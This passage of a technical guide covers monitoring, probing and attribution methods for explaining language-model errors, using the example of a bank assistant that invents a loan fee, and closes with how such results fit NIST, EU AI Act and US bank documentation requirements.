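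*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of test to detect people who try to copy a model by sending it many questions. Each question looks ordinary, but a few hundred together can differ from normal traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes monitoring for a service with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the system compares structured stand-ins for the users' data rather than the data itself.

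Poorly chosen reference texts can make monitoring little better than chance. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores prompts to AI agents by their similarity to reference examples, and reports an AUC, the probability that the scores rank a random deviating prompt and a random normal one correctly. The first version used general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which don't resemble prompts like "how do I refactor this function?", and its AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Changes to the examples and the scoring raised it to 0.92. One change added ten examples of a kind that the detector had misclassified, so the final figure may be optimistic.

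Requests can drift without the summaries getting worse. For example, the bank may have launched a new kind of loan that the assistant handles well. Stable requests don't rule out a problem if the provider has updated the assistant, because the same requests can now produce different summaries. The bank should monitor requests and summaries separately, keep the embedding model fixed, and have people check a sample whenever either shifts.

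### Training a probe

Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model and wants to train a probe, a small classifier of its hidden states, to test whether the model distinguishes late-payment charges from early repayment fees.

1. Collect several hundred passages of each kind and label them.
2. Run the model on each passage and save the hidden state *h* at one layer, for example at the last token.
3. Fit a weight for each dimension, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)) is close to 1 for early repayment fees and close to 0 for late-payment charges.
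4. Measure the accuracy on passages from contracts that played no part in the fitting.

Keeping whole contracts apart in step 4 matters because passages from the same contract resemble each other. Hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are also strongly correlated, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) never tests a probe on a chain used to train it.

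Probes can be useful predictors even when nobody knows what the model does with the information they detect. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes use hidden states from before a model starts its answer to predict whether the answer will be right. A bank that uses a model to read contracts could send the ones the model is most likely to get wrong to a member of staff. Long reasoning can make the prediction harder. In one test on GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76.

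A neural network isn't always the better choice, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model represents those labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

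| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real task, but the large network could have done nearly as well by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives a word like "love" the same random label whether it is a noun or a verb. The comparison is still a useful warning about memorisation, but the selectivity score doesn't measure how much linguistic information the model encodes.

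The bank could give each standard clause wording a random label and keep that label the same across all contracts. If its probe scores 96% on the real distinction and 91% on the random labels, the probe may only be recognising the bank's standard clauses. The test contracts must contain wordings that also appeared in training, since no probe can predict a random label for a wording it hasn't seen.

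### Information that the model doesn't use

A selective probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. It might represent the difference between the two kinds of charge perfectly and still write the wrong fee because of something else, such as the heading above the clause. To test this, the analyst changes the hidden state and watches the output. Let *d* be the probe's direction, which is its list of weights scaled to length 1:

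removal: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

steering: *h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Removal deletes the component of the hidden state, *h*, along that direction, *d*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Steering moves the state along the direction by a chosen amount, α. After either change, the analyst recomputes the score from the bank's checklist, the log-probability of "an" minus that of "no". The analyst also makes the same change along random directions as a control, since any disturbance can affect the output.

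*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states whether a statement is true. It split the probe's direction into features, using a network that breaks hidden states into many separate components. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The model therefore used part of what the probe had found, but the probe's weights alone would not have shown which part.

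*Decodability is Not Causality* counted only interventions that left the model's text coherent. This matters because removing enough of any hidden state will change the answer by breaking the model.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that identified the truth with 100% accuracy, but small doses of steering along its direction had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. The model had given no truthful answers in those trials before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. The largest of these doses was also only 8.6% of the typical size of a hidden state. In other cases, removing a direction may have no effect because the model carries the same information in a second direction.

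### Probes on new data

Probes vary in how well they generalize beyond their training data. The probes in *H-Probes* (2026) were trained to recover the structure of tree diagrams with one or two levels, and they also worked on trees with three or four levels and on maths problems. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that rate how well language learners write did not generalize to other collections of learners' texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

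The most systematic evidence comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are, then tested them on data that differed more and more from the training data. Their score measures how well a probe picks out the worst answers, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. For one of the best designs, a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were:

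| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe: probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

New probes trained on each dataset still worked there, so the hidden states still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness had changed. The probe's performance fell less when answers were graded by a language model rather than by an automatic consistency score, but on long answers it still dropped from 0.33 to between 0.08 and 0.14.

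A loan summary is a long answer, so a ready-made probe trained on general questions would probably be almost no help in finding invented fees. The bank would need several hundred of its own summaries with the errors marked, and it should test the probe again whenever it changes the contract template or the model. For short answers, such as the amount of a single fee, the bank should first try using the probability the model assigns to the answer. This method needs no training, and it did better than this probe on every kind of new data.

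## Testing an explanation and choosing between methods

The bank can check a probe against labelled examples, but nobody has a label for which clause led to the 23-euro fee, so attributions have to be tested indirectly. Most tests remove the highest-scoring text and measure whether the output changes more than when other text is removed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the probability of an answer falls as the analyst removes the parts of a prompt one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. Take the contract of four sentences again:

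- A: "The bank takes all charges from the current account."
- B: "Each late payment costs 23 euros."
- C: "The customer may repay early at no cost."
- D: "Changing the payment date costs 40 euros."

Leave-one-out ranked them B, A, C, D. A ranking by similarity to the summary's sentence about early repayment might be C, B, A, D. With invented numbers, the probability of "23 euros" is:

| Order of deletion | None deleted | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
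|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| C, B, A, D | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The last column is the area under the curve, with the length of the whole contract set to 1. Each deletion covers a quarter of that length, so the first row's area is ¼ × (0.2025 + 0.0425 + 0.04 + 0.03) ≈ 0.08, where each number in brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities.

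A smaller area is better because it means the answer becomes unlikely sooner. The second ranking's top sentence has nothing to do with the number, but this ranking also clearly beats the random average because it puts the right sentence second. An analyst who reads only the area would miss the irrelevant top sentence, so it helps to check the first step of the curve too.

An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds the parts back, again with the highest-ranked first. Here a larger area is better.

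Comprehensiveness and sufficiency reduce the same idea to one cut-off, such as the top sentence or the top 20% of tokens:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full prompt) − *p*(prompt without the top parts)

sufficiency = *p*(full prompt) − *p*(top parts alone)

For sentence B, comprehensiveness is 0.36 − 0.045 = 0.315. If "23 euros" has a probability of 0.42 when B is the only sentence left, sufficiency is 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The negative value isn't a mistake, because sentence B alone makes the answer more likely than the full contract does, now that the competing figure of 40 euros is gone. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found the same pattern when a small model assessed how urgently patients needed care. The top-scoring clinical words alone gave a higher probability than the whole case description.

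Papers differ in what they measure and in which direction counts as good, so the numbers from two papers are rarely comparable.

### Planted causes and randomised weights

An analyst can also test a method on a case where the source of the output is already known. The bank could add the sentence "The reference code of this contract is QX7714" and ask the assistant for the code. No model could have learned the code in training, so the sentence must be the source, and a method that doesn't rank it first has failed. ContextCite passed such a test by finding almost all the instructions that its developers had hidden in documents.

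Copying a code is much simpler than misreading a clause, though, so a method can pass this test and still miss the cause of the fee. For a harder test, the bank can take a real error whose source it has already confirmed with a counterfactual prompt, and check whether the attribution on the original contract points to that source.

Errors caused by missing text are harder to explain. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested a method based on Shapley values on features inside a model rather than on words in a prompt. The method detected inserted sentiment well above chance but could not locate deleted sentiment. The bank could run into a similar limit if one contract template leaves out the sentence that early repayment is free, and the assistant invents a fee only for that template. An attribution can only score text that is present, so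 it would attribute the fee to other clauses.

A third check tests whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for image models. The analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and computes the attribution again. The random weights contain nothing the model learned about loans, so if the new map of the contract looks much like the original, the map reflects the text or the method rather than what the model learned. Some popular methods failed this check in the paper's experiments. A language-model method that always gives high scores to the opening tokens, or to digits, could fail in the same way.

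Passing this check proves little, because a map can change completely and still be wrong both times. It also requires the model's weights.

### Unnatural inputs

Deletion tests and leave-one-out share a weakness. A contract with half of its words missing doesn't resemble the model's training data, so the answer may become unlikely because the text is broken rather than because the deleted words mattered.

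Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. In the worked example, leave-one-out was bound to win the first step, since it ranks sentences by what that step measures. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss this advantage for Value Zeroing, a method that blanks each token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. They say that in theory it should set the upper limit on a test that removes tokens and measures the change in probability. They instead counted how often the predicted label flipped, which weakens the advantage. Value Zeroing still came first on Llama-3.1-8B and second on Mistral-7B. It took 45 seconds per film review on the Llama model, compared with 0.3 seconds for reading the attention weights.

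One way to avoid broken text is to average over natural replacements. Shilpika and colleagues compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one token could be anything:

*A* = log [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / Σᵥ *q*(*v*) *p*(*y* | *x* with *v* in that position) ]

Here *q*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to token *v* in that position, given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the model gives "late" in sentence B a probability of 0.7, "missed" 0.2 and "early" 0.1, and that "23 euros" has probabilities of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.10 with these three words. The weighted average is 0.322, and the score is log(0.36 / 0.322) = 0.11. The score is low partly because the rest of the sentence makes "late" easy to predict. A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with words drawn from *q* in that position.

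The exact calculation needs the response's probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position. Shilpika and colleagues applied it to seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. This test illustrates the method but is too small to rank it against others.

Jantsch and colleagues, who removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, which move information between positions. They compared each head's score with the result of activation patching, which overwrites the head's activity and measures how the output changes. Over 200 prompts, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Rankings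 of clauses are probably similar, so the top clauses can be reliable even when the order further down is meaningless.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

Zhao and Shan tried to make deletion tests gentler when they introduced ReAGent. Their test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks it otherwise, instead of deleting the top-scoring tokens. A token that scores 0.9 is kept in nine runs out of ten on average. The test uses all the scores and needs no cut-off.

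Write *D*(kept) for the distance between the next-token probabilities before and after this random blanking, and *D*(blank) for the distance when the analyst blanks everything. The soft version of sufficiency is

max(0, *D*(blank) − *D*(kept)) / *D*(blank)

and a higher value is better. The soft version of comprehensiveness is *D*(removed) / *D*(blank), where "removed" means that each token survives with a probability of 1 minus its score.

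Huang and Chan noticed that the test compares methods while letting them keep different numbers of words. A method with higher scores overall keeps more words, and more words usually preserve the answer better, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews with the Llama model, gradient methods kept about 20 words on average and random scores kept 80. Random scores came second on sufficiency with 0.132, ahead of every established method, the best of which scored 0.089.

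The correction gives every method the same retention rate, π. It raises each score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average of the new scores is π. For example, two methods might score the four sentences of the contract like this:

| | B | A | C | D | Sentences kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| Method 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
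| Method 1 with α = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The two methods give the same order, but the old test would favour the second because it keeps more of the input. At a retention rate of 0.45, both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test at rates from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

They also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. At each layer, it multiplies three things: how sensitive the next token's logit is to each number in the attention output, how closely token *i* matches what the current position is looking for, and the information that token *i* supplies:

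*Hᵢ* = max(0, Σ_c *w_c* λᵢ *vᵢ_c*)

The method adds up these values over several layers. Because it discards negative values, it shows only what supported an answer.

With the correction, no method was clearly best on sufficiency. On each of the two models, seven of the eight attribution methods scored within 0.02 of each other, and random scores came last. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words.

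Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness score on both models, 0.919 to 0.887 on one and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes entirely from one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions on which all the scores were unusually high. Without it, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and plain attention weights average 0.57. Huang and Chan also tried several numbers of layers for each model and dataset and kept the one that scored best on their own measures, an advantage the other methods didn't have. The stronger argument for Grad-ELLM is speed, since it takes about a third of a second per review, while Integrated Gradients takes six seconds with only 16 steps.

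Even by the corrected comprehensiveness score, random importance scores did better than attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on one model, and better than the plain gradient on the other. Either those methods are poor or the measure is, and we can't tell which from these scores alone.

### Comparing every result with chance

The average of one random ranking says little about a single explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. They keep the top 20% of tokens and compute how much of the prediction survives:

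retention = (*s*(kept tokens) − *s*(empty input)) / (*s*(full input) − *s*(empty input))

In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with nothing left. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. They then calculate retention for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the explanation has higher retention than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

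Beating 46 of 50 random sets is weaker evidence than it sounds. The p-value is the number of random sets that did at least as well, plus 1, divided by 51, which gives 5/51, or about 0.10. A single explanation has to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets to get below 0.05. Over hundreds of texts, though, the average win rate is a fairly precise measure of a method.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 texts from each of four English datasets. They compared attention weights with gradients. They removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by infilling, which replaced them with stretches of text from other examples after filtering out words that would reveal the answer.

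Switching from deletion to infilling sometimes reversed the result. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights on Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with infilling. For long film reviews, the win rate on the same model rose from 71% with deletion to 92% with infilling. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, both tests gave about 77%, differing by less than a percentage point. Agreement between the two tests is better evidence than a high score from one. A third option, masking, was useless here. On GPT-2, the masked text produced degenerate outputs, which reduced the win rate of attention weights from 60% to 13%.

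The results also depended on the cut-off and the wording of the prompt. When GPT-2 judged the sentiment of German texts, gradients beat attention by 55% to 47% with a cut-off of 10% of the tokens, but lost by 42% to 67% with a cut-off of 50%. Rewording the prompt for the sentence task raised the gradient win rate on the same model from 15% to 69%.

The paper reports that 18 of the 56 English results with deletion were worse than chance, but nine of those were within five percentage points of chance and only two were below 40%. The failure was clear in some short reviews, where gradients on Llama 3.1 put the most weight on the word "a" and ignored the adjectives, and the explanation did worse than every random set.

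For the sentence task, people had marked the words that justify each answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that overlapped more with these human rationales had higher win rates, and found that they didn't. Across three models, with 351 to 493 examples for each combination of model and method, no correlation exceeded 0.04 in either direction. Samples of this size can't rule out a correlation of 0.1, and a win rate from 50 random sets is a noisy measure for a single text. But the results do rule out the strong relationship that people rely on when they trust an explanation because it highlights sensible words, so a lawyer's approval of the highlighted clauses can't replace a test.

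### What an attribution can't tell you

Some questions are beyond a whole class of methods, however well they perform in these tests. The proof is in a paper that a journal published in 2024, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. An example with one input shows the idea. Take two models, a reference input of 0 and a real input of 2:

*f*₁(*x*) = *x* / 2

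*f*₂(*x*) = 2*x* up to *x* = 1, and 3 − *x* after that

Both outputs go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input, so by completeness the attribution must be 1 in both cases. Yet a small increase in *x* raises the first output and lowers the second. If *x* were an applicant's income and *f* the score for a loan, the attribution would be the same whether the applicant should be advised to earn slightly more or slightly less.

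The general theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, the attribution of each input depends on its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a common way of computing Shapley values, are both complete and linear.
- The input can vary around its real value, and the reference lies outside the range of values that the question is about.
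- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the real input with very different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose an analyst uses such a method to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to changes near the real input, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second when it is true, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is true. Taking the worst case over all possible models,

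specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does just as well at answering questions such as whether raising an input would help and whether the output responds to that input at all.

Because a worst case might be too contrived to occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks, none of them language models, on each of eight datasets of tables and images. They then compared each method's results with what happened when they changed the inputs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to small changes around the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

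These attributions still have meaning despite the theorem. In the example, the attribution of 1 correctly measures how much the output changes between 0 and 2. It is a mistake to use it to infer what happens just above 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own reply is that an analyst with a precise question can test it directly, by changing the input and running the model. They work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the input, and the analyst wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when one input moves by up to δ. With *n* random trials, a simple test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

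1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials to reach a sensitivity over 90%, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

So direct testing is practical only for narrow questions. The bank can use a few hundred summaries to find out whether the fee disappears when it deletes the late-payment clause, but it can't try every combination of 60 clauses. It makes sense to use attributions to choose which clauses to test, and then to judge their effect by deleting or editing them.

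### Recent comparisons

Published comparisons on language models disagree about which method is best, although attention weights have done better than their reputation suggests. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights averaged over the model beat Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, scoring 72.4 against 61.6 on questions about a paragraph. In Huang and Chan's label-flip test, which included 2,000 film reviews and 2,000 short review sentences, attention came first on Mistral. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, attention beat gradients on all seven models for short reviews and on six of the seven for sorting news by topic, although their paper recommends gradients for the news task.

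Methods that delete many words together seem to work better than leave-one-out. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compared five rankings on 100 texts with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and a variant of it beat leave-one-out, as one would expect if the texts are repetitive. Replacing words with a mask marker instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on one task from 0.658 to 0.584 but did not change the order of the methods.

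Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE, which follows influence through a model's reasoning, improved on the base methods in all 40 deletion tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, by an average of 11%. The tests used 500 examples from two datasets and repeated the same models and texts across five base methods and two similar measures, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent confirmations.

Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and tasks with short answers. Huang and Chan repeated theirs on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where attention weights were best on sufficiency and Grad-ELLM was narrowly best on comprehensiveness. These results don't show which method works best for a 200-word loan summary. The bank would learn more from testing the methods on 50 of its own contracts with planted or confirmed causes than from any published ranking.

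### When two methods disagree

Explanation methods normally disagree with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers also compared six methods on a news classifier that used a now-outdated type of network. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both.

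How serious a disagreement between methods looks depends on the measure. Suppose one method's top three clauses are the late-payment clause, the table of charges and the heading, and another method reverses the first two. Feature agreement, the share of top clauses that appear in both lists, is 3/3. Rank agreement, the share that also have the same position in both, is 1/3. The bank would test the same three clauses either way. A difference in sign is more serious, because one method then scores a clause as counting toward the fee and the other scores it as counting against the fee.

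Krishna and colleagues also asked people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Taking a vote among methods doesn't show which explanation is correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that how much methods agreed with each other did not track how well they matched the effects of direct interventions. Similar methods can make the same mistake. For example, when a fact appears twice in a prompt, all methods that delete one part at a time can miss its importance because the other copy remains.

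Some disagreement may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can be both faithful and stable, because several models can predict equally well while relying on different features. For example, an updated assistant might read the charge from the table instead of the clause, and a faithful ranking would then have to change.

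When two methods disagree, the bank can follow this rule:

1. Check that both explain the same output and score, hold the same text fixed, and give credit to the same parts. If not, correct this and run them again.
2. List the clauses on which they differ most. Don't average the two maps or choose the more convincing one.
3. Delete each disputed clause and recompute the score, then replace it with neutral text and do the same. Delete the disputed clauses together as well, in case they repeat each other.
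4. Compare the effects with those of removing other clauses of similar length.
5. Rely on a clause only if deletion and replacement both show an effect larger than those comparisons. If they conflict, report both results and record the cause as unresolved.

Suppose a gradient map ranks the heading "Fees and charges" highest, while leave-one-out ranks the late-payment clause highest. In the earlier example, removing the heading left the preference for "an" over "no" unchanged, while removing the clause reversed it. If replacing each with neutral text gives the same results, the bank should report the clause. The gradient map may still be accurate for very small changes to the heading.

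### Choosing a technique

| | Gradient attribution | Occlusion | Counterfactual prompts | Embedding analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Which tokens is the score most sensitive to? | How much does the answer depend on this part being there? | Does changing this detail change the output? | Which texts are similar, and what information do the model's vectors carry? |
| **Access** | Weights | Log-probabilities, or many runs with text output | Text output | Hidden states for a probe; a separate embedding model for comparing texts |
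| **Cost** | One forward and one backward pass; 20 to 200 times as much for Integrated Gradients | One run per part, so 61 for a contract of 60 clauses | Often hundreds of outputs for each version | One run per text, plus several hundred labelled examples for a probe |
| **Strongest use** | Finding words and phrases to test in a long prompt | Ranking clauses for a single output | Confirming a suspected cause, or testing one attribute | Finding groups of failures and gaps in testing |
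| **Characteristic false conclusion** | "Clause 9 scored near zero, so it played no part" | "No single deletion changed the answer, so the contract didn't matter" | "The output changed with the customer's gender, so the assistant is biased" | "The probe can tell the charges apart, so the model uses the difference" |
| **Check that exposes it** | Delete the clause and recompute the score | Delete every copy of the fact together, then the whole contract | Make a control edit of the same size | Change the hidden state along the probe's direction and along random ones |

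## Recording explanation results in a risk assessment

Most people who rely on an explanation did not run the tests behind it. A manager decides whether the bank's assistant stays in use, and an auditor may review that decision a year later, after the bank has moved to a newer model. Both depend on what the analyst wrote down, usually in a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong with a system, how likely and harmful each failure is, and what the organisation will do about it.

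### One line in NIST's profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) adapts the agency's general framework to generative AI. One of its suggested actions, MS-2.9-001, is to apply and document explanation results. Its five examples are analysis of embeddings, counterfactual prompts, gradient-based attributions, surrogate models (which NIST groups with model compression) and occlusion, or "term reduction".

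NIST defines twelve risks of generative AI and links each action to the risks it addresses. It links this action only to confabulation, which includes invented facts as well as outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict what the model has already written. The early repayment fee therefore counts as confabulation, even though the number 23 is in the contract. NIST gives a similar example, in which a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

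The action includes no instructions for running the five techniques, no threshold for a meaningful effect and no test of whether an explanation is faithful. The five are only examples, so using one is enough, and no result would count as a failure. A bank that adds a heat map to its file has arguably completed the action. The profile may cover explanation so briefly because the working group behind it concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure.

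Other actions in the same profile fill some of the gaps:

| Action | What NIST suggests | Consequence for the bank's file |
|---|---|---|
| MS-1.1-009 | Document risks that resist measurement, and explain why | If the bank rents its model, note that it could not compute gradients |
| MS-2.5-001 | Don't extrapolate from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments | Don't draw conclusions about all contracts from one |
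| MS-2.5-003 | Check the sources and citations in outputs, before release and afterwards | Compare the charges in summaries with the contracts |
| MS-2.9-002 | Document the model's purpose, limitations, data and any fine-tuning or retrieval | Record which model, instructions and documents produced the summary |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure performance across demographic groups, partly with counterfactual prompts | File the test of Ms Berg's gender under bias |
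| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the error in each metric and show that it measures the intended concept | Report how often the rule that detects invented fees is wrong |

Counterfactual prompts appear twice in the profile, for confabulation under MS-2.9-001 and for harmful bias under MS-2.11-002. An organisation that files all its explanation results under confabulation could leave the bias entry empty even though it has run the right test. MS-2.11-002 also suggests statistical tests and measures such as demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets an outcome. It doesn't mention control edits, but the bank should add them because Ms Berg's first name alone accounted for nearly all the apparent effect of her gender.

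MS-2.13-001 is the most demanding for an analyst because it calls for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a metric captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Attribution scores would not be a valid measure of confabulation, since the invented fee had a high-scoring source and the correct 14-day period did not. The bank could not use an average of the scores to estimate how often the assistant invents charges.

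The same action asks for the size of the measurement error, which the bank can estimate for the rule that flags invented fees. Suppose staff label 500 summaries by hand, 200 with an invented fee and 300 without. The rule catches 196 of the 200 and wrongly flags 3 of the 300, so its detection rate is 98% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. The bank can then correct any rate that the rule produces:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

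If the rule flags 36% of summaries, the corrected rate is 0.35 / 0.97, or 36.1%. If it flags 5%, the corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.97, or 4.1%. The correction matters most for low rates, which the bank hopes to see after a repair.

The profile is voluntary. In mid-2026, NIST stated on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that it was revising the general framework, but it still listed the July 2024 profile for generative AI. No replacement seems to have appeared by November. The action numbers may change, so the bank should note which edition it used.

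### The EU's documentation duties

The EU AI Act is binding, but its most detailed documentation duties cover only the systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text on what the provider of such a system must tell deployers, the organisations that use it. Three of the required items concern explanation:

- the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable"
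- information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, again "where applicable"
- the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret

The provider must also state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This requirement isn't qualified by "where applicable", so a provider must report accuracy even if it argues that its system has no explanation features to describe.

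The article names no technique, but the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* says explanation techniques can help a provider comply with all three items. That seems reasonable, though a provider could also give deployers clear instructions and a list of known errors to help them interpret an output.

Providers must also keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces later items, including a description of how appropriate the performance metrics are for the specific system. This description resembles NIST's request for construct validity, and a bank could use one analysis for both.

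These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 employees can now use simplified technical documentation if they also meet a limit on turnover or assets.

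An assistant that only summarises a contract probably isn't high-risk, because it doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. That would change if a bank used the same model to help decide who gets a loan.

Companies can't yet rely on detailed standards for any of this. A provider that follows one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

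### What bank supervisors expect

In the United States, a bank might consult the guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced new guidance in April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from it because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

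The guidance contains no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for not following it. They also announced a request for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for risk management at banks. A US bank therefore has to manage the risk of invented fees, but this guidance won't help it decide what to record about an explanation.

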